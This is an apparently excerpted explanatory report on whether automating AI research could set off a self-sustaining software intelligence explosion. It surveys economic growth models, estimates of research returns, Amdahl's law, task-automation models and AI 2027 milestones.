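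The first estimate is more fragile than the second. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the line between substitutes and complements. The second stayed near or below zero in every test. They also note that accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result if the first estimate were correct, but it changed it completely. This favours the second estimate, but only slightly, because the data are so poor. Neither estimate distinguishes good researchers from average ones.

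Companies could provide much better data by publishing how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI models, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask them to do in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Real figures would then replace Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a third.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. They also propose testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. An AI company could adapt the first test by giving groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 average AI researchers the same number of chips.

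### Three imaginary companies

A thought experiment offers another way to estimate what extra labour is worth when compute stays the same. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a normal AI company, one with much less labour and one with much more.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
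| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier company | Like a frontier company after rapid hiring | Among the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's AI researchers would work at 50 times human speed, so its 50 years are only one calendar year. Each experiment would seem to them to take 50 times as long, so a company with 10 million chips would seem to have only 200,000.

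Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is at least as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so they infer that AutomatedCorp should make progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why a large cut in labour would slow a company much more than a large increase would speed it up.

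Greenblatt and Lifland concede several possible explanations. Researchers duplicate more of each other's work as their number grows. The thought experiment allows for this by making AutomatedCorp's workforce 50 times as large as NormalCorp's, but SlowCorp's only five times smaller. A week may also be disproportionately short, because people need time to get started. And losing a few excellent researchers may hurt more than gaining thousands of them helps.

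Companies may also have found a good balance between staff and compute. A wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water would lose most of the crop, but one with a hundred times as much would gain little. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that AI research is so finely balanced, because its compute grew more than ten million-fold in about twelve years without becoming useless.

LessWrong commenters on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* disputed that reply. One argued that the number of experiments near frontier size matters more than total compute, and that this number had not grown. Another suggested that a company could stop making its models larger and train them with perhaps a thousandth of the compute it could use. It would give up about four years' worth of algorithmic progress but could then run many experiments near full size.

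Another reader pointed out that AI companies built their methods around the staff and compute they have. SlowCorp can't complete a normal training run in a week. If companies had always worked under its limits, they would probably have developed faster training methods and automated more of their experiments. SlowCorp would then do better than we imagine, and the expected gain from AutomatedCorp would be smaller.

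The figure of 20 times depends heavily on AutomatedCorp having the best researchers in the world. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey gave a 6.25-fold gap between companies with only the best researchers and companies with only median ones. If that gap held here, 200,000 median researchers at 50 times human speed would make AutomatedCorp only about three times as fast as NormalCorp. This calculation is rough, since the survey asked about companies of ordinary size and speed, but the result falls within the range the five interviewees gave.

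### Waiting for training runs

Long training runs could delay progress even if the company had enough compute for its experiments. A frontier model takes about three months to train, so researchers who found an important improvement might have to wait that long to benefit from it fully. They could keep working with the old model in the meantime.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much the need to retrain models would slow acceleration once AI does all the research. A company that doubles its training efficiency can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Forethought assumes that efficiency would have to double about five times before AI progress became twice as fast. Halving the training time as well would take a sixth doubling. Progress would still accelerate,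 but each doubling of its pace would take about 20 per cent more work. In an extreme case where one doubling of efficiency was enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the requirement to two.

Retraining delays progress more if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's spreadsheet models, capability grows without limit after 5 months if improvements take effect immediately. With retraining, this takes 16 months if the first run lasts 100 days, or 10 months if it lasts 30 days. No real system would become infinitely capable, but the comparison shows how much time a company could save by starting with shorter runs.

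Companies could shorten the wait in several ways:

- **Spend efficiency gains on speed.** To cut a 90-day run to a week, a company would need to make training about 13 times as efficient. At one doubling every 4.5 months, that is nearly 17 months of progress, none of which would make the model more capable. If research were already ten times as fast, it would take less than two months.
- **Use more chips for each run.** The company would have to divide the training calculations among many more chips without losing much speed, although some steps have to happen in order. It would also have to take the extra chips from experiments or from running its AI researchers.
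- **Keep improving the same model.** Companies already train finished models further to make them better at reasoning and using tools. To replace new training runs, this would have to keep producing large gains from the same underlying model. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.
- **Improve how the model runs.** Better scaffolding and cheaper inference need no new training run, so a company can use them within days.

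Cheaper inference would let a company quickly add more AI researchers of average ability, but they would still have to share the same chips for experiments. To make better use of those chips, the company would need researchers with better judgement, and it would probably have to train a new model to get them.

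## When would a speed-up in AI research sustain itself?

Even with enough chips and short training runs, progress could slow down at a company whose AI does all the research. Each improvement lets the company run more AI researchers but also makes the next improvement harder to find.

Chan and colleagues describe these two effects with an equation that economists often use for innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

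A stands for software quality, dA/dt for how fast it rises, and E for research effort. λ is the duplication parameter, and β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of software quality cuts the same researchers' monthly percentage gain by about 30 per cent. The equation leaves out shortages of compute or data.

In the simplest version of the model, software quality doubles when the company can run twice as many copies of its AI on the same chips. Research effort is then proportional to quality, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting kA in place of E and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

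growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

When quality doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the greater difficulty divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is larger than β, stays the same if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

Measuring r is easier than measuring λ or β. If research effort grows at a steady rate, quality eventually grows r times as fast, because at that rate the extra effort offsets the extra difficulty. So if effort doubles every year and quality quadruples, r is 2.

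The table shows a fully automated loop with a λ of 0.6 and a first doubling that takes 4.5 months.

| r | β | Time for the first ten doublings | Length of the tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.9 | 136 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 0.6 | 45 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 26 months | 1.3 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as good. The company reaches that point even if r is 0.67, but it takes more than eleven years.

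### What changes if the researchers are average

Suppose each copy does only a fraction q of the work that an excellent researcher would do. Research effort becomes qkA, and the growth rate becomes:

growth rate = q^λ × k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The lower quality multiplies the growth rate by q^λ but does not change the exponent λ−β, so r stays the same. If λ is 0.6 and q is one-tenth, the company makes progress a quarter as fast at every level of software quality. With an r of 1.5, its first ten doublings take 104 months instead of 26, but each doubling is still shorter than the one before. Running ten times as many copies would make up the difference.

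In this model, an average AI starts slower, but its loop accelerates under the same condition as a brilliant AI's. This is the best theoretical reason to think that average ability might be enough. But the model assumes that average researchers can do every part of the work, that enough of them can replace an excellent one, and that the amount of useful effort has no upper limit.

It also assumes that q stays constant as research gets harder, which is doubtful. An average researcher may be a tenth as productive as an excellent one while easy improvements last, but only a hundredth as productive once only hard ones remain. Suppose q falls by 24 per cent each time software quality doubles. Research effort then grows only in proportion to A^0.6, so an r of 1.5 has the same effect as an r of 0.9, and the average AI's speed-up would fade even though the excellent AI's would accelerate.

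The assumption could also be too pessimistic, because the AI researchers may build successors that are better at research as well as cheaper to run. If q rises by 41 per cent each time A doubles, effort grows in proportion to A^1.5, and an r of 0.8 has the same effect as an r of 1.2. So whether the loop accelerates depends less on how good the AI is at the start than on whether its ability keeps up with the difficulty of the work.

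In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) says that models in which better software only adds copies of the AI describe a labour explosion, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an intelligence explosion. He treats these copy-only models as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### How large is r?

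Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares the pace of software improvement with growth in the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson estimate that the compute needed to train or run a language model of a given ability halves about every six months. Their estimate is a compromise between two figures. An Epoch AI study of training found a halving time of about eight months, but left out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training. The falling price of running models suggests about four months, but part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

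Eth and Davidson conclude that AI software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which would put r above 1. Other kinds of software give less reason for confidence. They cite a study of algorithms for many different problems, which found that nearly half the types of algorithm had barely improved over several decades when used on very large datasets. *Estimating Idea Production* estimates r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, so a fully automated loop with those returns would fade.

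Newer data can give almost any answer. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of how fast training efficiency improves at frontier companies, which run from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. They also cite estimates that the companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year. Comparing the two growth rates on a logarithmic scale gives these values of r:

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | r if staff doubled each year | r if staff tripled each year |
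|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Most of these values are above 1, but they are calculated as if the staff produced all the progress. The supply of AI chips was also growing about 3.3-fold a year, and in a self-sustaining loop it would not grow at all. Companies also use ideas from outside, so their own staff numbers are a poor measure of the effort behind their progress.

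Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, tries to correct for the growth in compute. It starts from Epoch AI's data on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled, and then adjusts that figure step by step.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
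| More efficient training also yields more capable AI researchers | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after their main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware bring new easy improvements | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software advances up to 2030 | 1.2 |

Several steps are guesses, so Davidson and Houlden use a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6. They think there is about a 60 per cent chance that r starts above 1.

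For average researchers, the step from 1.4 to 2.8 matters most. This step assumes that a twofold gain in training efficiency is equivalent to four times as many copies, because the company can use the gain to train a more capable AI. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a somewhat lower value, while studies of human productivity suggested a higher one.

A company that made its AI cheaper to run but no more capable would not get this benefit. Davidson and Houlden estimate r at 1 to 2 for that case, but they leave out the three reductions at the bottom of the table, which would lower it to 0.3 to 0.6. On these rough figures, a company that used every improvement to run more average copies would see its progress fade, and it would also have to make the copies better to keep accelerating.

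Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three areas of AI research and got somewhat higher values. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Only the last excludes values below 1, at which the loop would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who published in each area. This leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas helped, which distorts the estimate of r if their numbers grew at a different rate from those counted.

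### Chan and colleagues' calculation

To estimate how quickly a fully automated loop would speed up, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results. They get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which makes r about 1.39.

The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. For progress to become ten times as fast, quality has to double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine and assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does now:

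4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

This calculation does not require excellent researchers at the start. In it, the first doubling takes as long as it does today, so the AI workforce only has to match the people it replaces. A company with 2,000 research staff could do that with 24,000 to 34,000 median-level copies, under the two middle assumptions in the earlier comparison of average and excellent researchers. With more copies, the loop would start faster.

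However, the 17-month figure depends heavily on λ, and a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It would mean doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which would require researchers to help one another far more than they duplicate each other's work. Most other estimates of λ are well below 1. The next table keeps r at 1.39 and changes only λ.

| λ | Doublings of quality before the pace is ten times as fast | Time this takes |
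|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 0.6 | 20 | 37 months |
| 0.4 | 30 | 54 months |

Thirty doublings would make software about a billion times as good, which may not be possible. So two people could agree that r is 1.39 and still disagree about whether anything dramatic would happen within a few years.

Chan and colleagues list several weaknesses in the estimates of r themselves:

- **Compute grew quickly while software improved.** Some improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when a company trains with a lot of compute but fairly small ones when it trains with little. If compute stopped growing, r would probably be lower than the historical data suggest.
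- **The estimates use training efficiency.** The number of copies a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them. Nobody knows whether r is similar for both.
- **Most estimates leave out some kinds of progress.** Better tools, and better ways to improve a model after its main training, would raise r.
- **Economists have tested these growth models only on slow growth.** Their data mostly show growth of a few per cent a year.

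They also point out that r must eventually fall below 1, because software can't improve forever.

### The first jump and the feedback

Davidson and Houlden model both the initial speed-up, when AI takes over the research, and the limits that eventually slow it down. Their simulation starts with 30 fast copies of each employee, the same workforce used in the interviews with five AI researchers. Their summary describes these copies as top experts, but the definition only requires them to be as good as the people they replace.

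Davidson and Houlden assume that this workforce makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. Most of the methods they tried gave higher figures. Interviews gave 10 when the question was about the total and 28 when it was about each source of improvement separately. A simple formula gave 15. They chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems will already have found many of the easy improvements.

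If all the copies were only as good as the median researcher, an eightfold jump would shrink to a threefold one, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey implies a cut to about 40 per cent.

To estimate how far software can improve, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They assume that training the first such AI takes about 10²⁸ calculations, while a person's brain does about 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. Software could therefore improve 10,000-fold before AI learns as efficiently as people do, though they allow for this figure to be 100 times higher or lower. They guess that the best possible software could be 10⁴ to 10¹⁰ times as efficient as human learning, because people see little data, spend much of their time on irrelevant things, and have brains with physical constraints that computers lack. In the simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches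 this limit.

The simulation gives a 57 per cent chance that software alone would produce at least three years' worth of AI progress within one year, and an 18 per cent chance of at least ten years' worth. In a version where AI takes over the research gradually, these figures are 59 and 32 per cent.

The 57 per cent chance includes cases in which progress does not feed itself. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so three years of AI progress equals six years of software progress. A company whose software progress became six times as fast would achieve that in a year, even if the pace never rose again. Their assumptions give about a 60 per cent chance of a first jump at least that large. If average copies cut every jump to 40 per cent of its size, that chance would fall to 27 per cent.

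With the median settings, the feedback adds little. r starts at 1.2 and drops to 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit. By then the pace of progress has risen only about 30 per cent above its level after the initial eightfold jump, and after that it falls. The loop is much more powerful if r starts at 2.5, when the pace doubles for roughly every five doublings of software quality.

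Some critics expect the acceleration to end much sooner. According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt it would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

### Is today's loop strong enough?

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), one of the philosopher David Thorstad's main reasons for doubt is that good ideas are getting harder to find. Chan and colleagues agree that returns to research have diminished in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development.

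But diminishing returns alone don't prove that an automated loop would fade. The computer-chip figures that Carl Shulman used imply an r of nearly 5, although companies also spent more on equipment. Thorstad's objection works only if returns to AI research diminish steeply enough to bring r below 1.

Cunningham and colleagues test the loop as it works today, while people still do much of the research. They calculate its strength by multiplying three numbers:

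strength = r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms)

Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 per cent. Progress accelerates without more staff or compute if the strength is above 1. In the fully automated model above, the two responses multiply to 1, so the condition is again that r is above 1.

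One analysis measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For the speed-up to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers suggest that each point has added about 9 per cent since companies introduced coding agents, which would be about 60 per cent of the increase needed. The true figure could be lower if engineers overestimate how much AI helps them, or if they write code faster but still have to wait for experiments.

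The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam (2026) thinks the loop is much weaker. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimates that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. His chart of the loop uses Cunningham and colleagues' model. If the threshold is 15 per cent per point, then by his estimate each point now raises research productivity by only 1.5 to 3 per cent.

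Naam also argues that companies need exponentially more resources, and perhaps better AI, just to keep up the present pace. He still expects AI to progress very rapidly compared with other technologies. He admits that he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and he wants better data.

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still increase progress a lot. While a company's staff and compute keep growing steadily, the loop multiplies the progress they would produce without it by 1 ÷ (1 − s), where s is the loop's strength.

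| Strength of the loop | Long-run pace, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1× |
| 0.2 | 1.25× |
| 0.6 | 2.5× |
| 0.9 | 10× |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating |

Naam's estimate implies that feedback hardly matters yet, while Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies that it already matters a lot. On the latter estimate, raising the strength of feedback from 0.6 to 0.9 would eventually make progress four times as fast without crossing the threshold at which the speed-up sustains itself.

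Neither estimate shows what would happen if AI did all the research. While people still do essential parts of it, a better AI can raise total research effort only so much, though this limit weakens as AI takes over more tasks. Cunningham and colleagues find that the gain from each point has been rising recently, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note published by METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call their calibration "very loose". They considered several reasons an acceleration might fade and found no overwhelming evidence for any of them.

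Even if the loop became strong enough to sustain itself, it might later weaken. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with some parts of model training than others, which could produce temporary growth spurts. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole about 1.8 times as efficient, but however much the process improves, training as a whole can't become more than twice as efficient. AI that is only average at research would probably face this problem early, because it is likely to do best on work that a computer can check quickly, such as making existing code run faster.

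Revenue could strengthen the loop, because more capable AI brings in more money to spend on chips and data. Growth that depends on extra chips is not self-sustaining in the sense used here, but its effects on the world could be just as large. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines feedback from technology with feedback from the wider economy. In one simple simulation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Cunningham and colleagues expect economic feedback to be slower than feedback from better software, because turning revenue into chips takes time.

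### The time between rounds of improvement

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made the whole workforce better. In practice, an AI has to develop an improvement, and the company has to build it into a new system before that system can start work. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it greatly affects how explosive the growth can be.

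Suppose a system's ability starts at 1, and each round adds the square of its current ability. If a round takes three months, ability rises to 2, then 6, 42 and 1,806 by the end of the first year, and to about 3.3 million three months later. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after three months, by which time the step-by-step version has only doubled.

Ord proves that ability can't become infinite in a finite time if every round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, however large the improvements are. Growth can still be faster than any exponential. To reach infinity, the rounds would have to shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period. In his example, AI researchers keep doubling the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so they finish infinitely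 many doublings within four years. No real company could do this, because making chips and training models always takes some time.

He therefore regards growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity as the default form of an intelligence explosion. The condition for acceleration stays the same: λ still has to be larger than β. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, so his values of r are not comparable with those above.)

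The 17-month calculation also looks optimistic given the generation time. Its third doubling of software quality takes about 2.6 months, which is already shorter than a three-month training run, and its ninth takes about two weeks.

Improvements that need no new training run could fit into that time. But many only give the company more copies of the same average researcher, and by Davidson and Houlden's figures, extra copies alone probably wouldn't keep progress accelerating. The slower rounds, which produce better researchers, would therefore limit how fast the loop could accelerate.

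## What if the AI cannot do every part of research?

A self-sustaining loop is easiest to model when AI does all the research, but an AI of average overall ability may be unable to do some parts of it. People would then have to do those parts at human speed, however many copies of the AI the company runs.

### How much the remaining work matters

Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally described computers with many processors, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster:

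overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, and N is how many times faster it gets. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with AI agents. The agents do the routine subtasks, while the work that needs human judgement takes as long as before.

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can do 90 days of the work a hundred times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9, but the other ten remain, so the project takes 10.9 days and the company works about 9 times as fast. If AI can speed up only half the work, the project takes 50.5 days and the company works about twice as fast.

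| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is 100 times as fast | If AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 90 per cent | 5.3× | 9.2× | 10× |
| 99 per cent | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

A company whose AI does 90 per cent of the research a hundred times as fast would gain almost nothing by making it faster. Getting the AI to do half of the remaining work would help far more. AI researchers of average ability are therefore at a disadvantage if large parts of the work are beyond them, because their main strengths are how many of them there are and how fast they work.

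Amdahl's law assumes that the company keeps doing the same mix of work. But a company with almost free coding would probably write more code and use it to save people's time elsewhere, for example by testing ideas that a person would otherwise have to think through.

### Separating what AI can do from how cheaply it does it

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, allows for this kind of substitution in a growth model of AI research. The standard model treats research effort as the sum of everyone's output. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

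In his model, research consists of many tasks, and AI improves in two ways. Capability, α, is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research output a company gets from each unit of inference compute on those tasks. People have to do the remaining tasks, and the company assigns people and AI copies to tasks to get the most research done.

The formula for total research effort resembles the one for compute and labour, but the weights now depend on how much of the work AI can do:

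research effort = (α^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

L is the number of human researchers, and X is how many researchers' worth of work the AI copies can supply. σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little work on another. If AI can do so many tasks that the copies can't supply enough work for all of them, people help with those tasks too, and total effort is L + X.

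Even unlimited copies can't raise research effort above a ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do:

ceiling = L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

If σ is 0, doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. When AI takes over half the tasks, the whole staff can move to the other half and do it twice as fast, so the ceiling is twice the staff's original output. With 90 per cent of tasks automated, the ceiling is 10 times the original output. These are the same limits as in Amdahl's law.

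Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, taken from GATE. At that value, the ceiling is about 6 times human output if half the tasks are automated and about 370 times if 90 per cent are. The ceiling is this high because the company can make up for a shortage of work on the remaining tasks by doing far more of the automated ones.

The table applies the formula to a company with 2,000 research staff. It shows effort as a multiple of what the staff would supply alone. In every row except the first, each copy of the AI is as productive as a staff member on the tasks it can do.

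| AI workforce | Half the tasks automated, σ = 0.61 | 90 per cent automated, σ = 0.61 | Half automated, σ = 0 | 90 per cent automated, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 copies, each a tenth as productive | 3.7× | 6× | 2× | 6× |
| 100,000 copies | 5.2× | 42× | 2× | 10× |
| 2 million copies | 5.8× | 207× | 2× | 10× |
| Unlimited copies | 6× | 370× | 2× | 10× |

With half the tasks automated, going from 100,000 copies to 2 million adds very little. A large workforce becomes valuable only when AI can do most of the work and σ is well above zero. Nobody has estimated σ for AI research tasks, so Tadepalli used a value from models of the wider economy.

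These figures are also for research effort, and the pace of progress rises more slowly than effort does. With a λ of 0.5, the 370-fold ceiling would make research about 19 times as fast, and the 6-fold ceiling about 2.4 times as fast.

### Why both kinds of improvement are necessary

Suppose software keeps making the copies cheaper, but they can still do only 90 per cent of the tasks. Research effort rises towards 370 times the staff's output and then levels off. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the work that doesn't become more productive takes up a growing share of the cost and eventually determines the overall pace.

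Suppose AI learns to do more of the tasks, but each copy produces no more than before and costs just as much to run. The company then has to spread the same workforce over more tasks. Even if AI could do every task, 100,000 copies and 2,000 people would do the work of at most 102,000 researchers. Once the workforce stopped growing, progress would slow as ideas became harder to find.

Tadepalli expresses both requirements as returns to research, much like r in the models of full automation. When cumulative research effort doubles, efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles, and capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles. Both must be above 1 for progress to keep accelerating, and the lower one determines how strongly it accelerates.

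In this model, the share of tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and acceleration is still possible. An AI workforce that can't do every task could therefore start an intelligence explosion, as long as each generation can do enough of the tasks that the previous one couldn't. Lowering its own running costs would not be enough.

Chan and colleagues also think hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion. They cite a growth model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research overcomes such tasks. But they point out that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or how much those tasks would slow progress.

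### What recent progress implies

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. He estimates that software makes AI about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while staff numbers at frontier companies have grown about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

The 2.5-fold figure is a weighted average of four widely differing estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running open models, which implies a 3.2-fold gain a year once the effect of better hardware is removed. The rest is split between three estimates of training efficiency, the lowest of which is only about 9 per cent a year. The price data alone would give returns of about 1.4, and the lowest training-efficiency estimate alone would give 0.1.

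Capability is harder to measure because there is no public list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Anthropic has divided its own research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each one, but has published only the totals. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead, which requires several assumptions:

- Each research task has a length, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it.
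- AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.
- Tasks count in proportion to the hours they take, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task.
- Among long tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates the same share of the hours that are left.

Tadepalli estimates from METR's tasks that each doubling of the time horizon removes about 60 per cent of the research hours people still have to do. If people still had to do half of all research hours, one doubling would cut that to 20 per cent and another to 8 per cent. Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. Together, these figures give capability returns of 3.45, well above 1, so each doubling of cumulative research effort would raise the human-limited ceiling about 11-fold.

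The capability estimate depends heavily on a small number of long tasks. Only 15 of his tasks took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours, so he has to extrapolate to projects lasting weeks or months. If he fitted the curve to all tasks above one hour, each doubling would automate only about 30 per cent of the remaining work, and capability returns would fall to about 1.4. A σ of 0 would lower them by a similar amount. With both changes, capability returns would be about 0.5, too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

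Task length is also a poor measure of what average researchers find difficult. Deciding which experiment to run next may take a person ten minutes, so Tadepalli's method counts that decision as automated once the AI's time horizon passes ten minutes, even if the AI chooses badly. METR's tasks also have a clear goal and automatic scoring, unlike choosing a research question.

His definition of efficiency has a related weakness. In the model, getting better at a task the AI can already do means being able to do more of it. Many poor attempts can therefore still replace a good one within each task. Tadepalli considers this more plausible for single tasks than for research as a whole. It may be true of testing code, but for choosing research directions it brings back the problem of the students and Radford.

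### Why 49 per cent is not a probability

To see how uncertain the result is, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of values for the six quantities in his calculation.

| Conditions met | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both, so progress keeps accelerating | 49 per cent |
| Capability only | 37 per cent |
| Efficiency only | 7 per cent |
| Neither | 7 per cent |

With ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, 49 per cent of the sampled combinations lead to acceleration. Different but equally reasonable ranges would give a different figure. None of the combinations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress led to acceleration, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did.

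The model also leaves out factors that could change the answer in either direction. It doesn't include limits on compute for experiments, which could stop an explosion that the model predicts. It also doesn't cover full automation, and it represents AI with better research taste than any human only as a gain in efficiency.

Tadepalli is more confident in his finding about which condition is harder to meet. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 per cent of draws. This is fairly encouraging for a workforce of average researchers, because much of the work of making models cheaper to run is engineering whose results a computer can score. But the finding relies on time horizons, which probably understate the gaps in an average AI's judgement.

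### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast for AI 2027 is more concrete about how AI might fill its gaps. They describe four milestones and estimate how much faster algorithmic progress would be at each one than without AI. They also estimate how long people alone would need to get from each milestone to the next without more hardware.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Pace of algorithmic progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone |
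|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding of the best engineer, 30 times as fast, with 30 agents for every human researcher | 5× | 15 per cent chance of none, otherwise about 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best researcher, at the same speed and in the same numbers | 25× | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level far above the best human | 250× | 95 years |
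| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task at a level far above the best human | 2,000× | Not applicable |

The superhuman coder is closest to an average researcher with gaps. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect its research taste to be at about the 25th percentile of a leading company's staff, though its coding would partly make up for this. They think an AI that matched the median researcher would arrive at most about three months before the superhuman coder in their scenario, so their estimate of its speed-up is probably a little below fivefold.

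They reach that figure by supposing that coding becomes about 100 times as fast. By Amdahl's law alone, coding would have to make up 81 per cent of research for that to give a fivefold speed-up overall. But Kokotajlo and Lifland expect nearly free coding to change how the company works:

- **Concentrating chips on the best project (1.5 to 3 times as fast).** Companies divide their chips among teams partly because each team spends a lot of time coding. If the code for the next experiment is ready almost at once, one team can make good use of all of them.
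- **Running smaller experiments (1.2 to 2 times).**
- **Wasting less compute (1.2 to 2 times).** AI coders can look for bugs before an experiment and stop it as soon as the result is clear.
- **Designing richer experiments (1.1 to 1.5 times).** One experiment might test several changes together.
- **Shared blind spots (0.8 to 1 times).** This factor reduces the gain.

Together these come to about 5.8 times, which they round down to 5.

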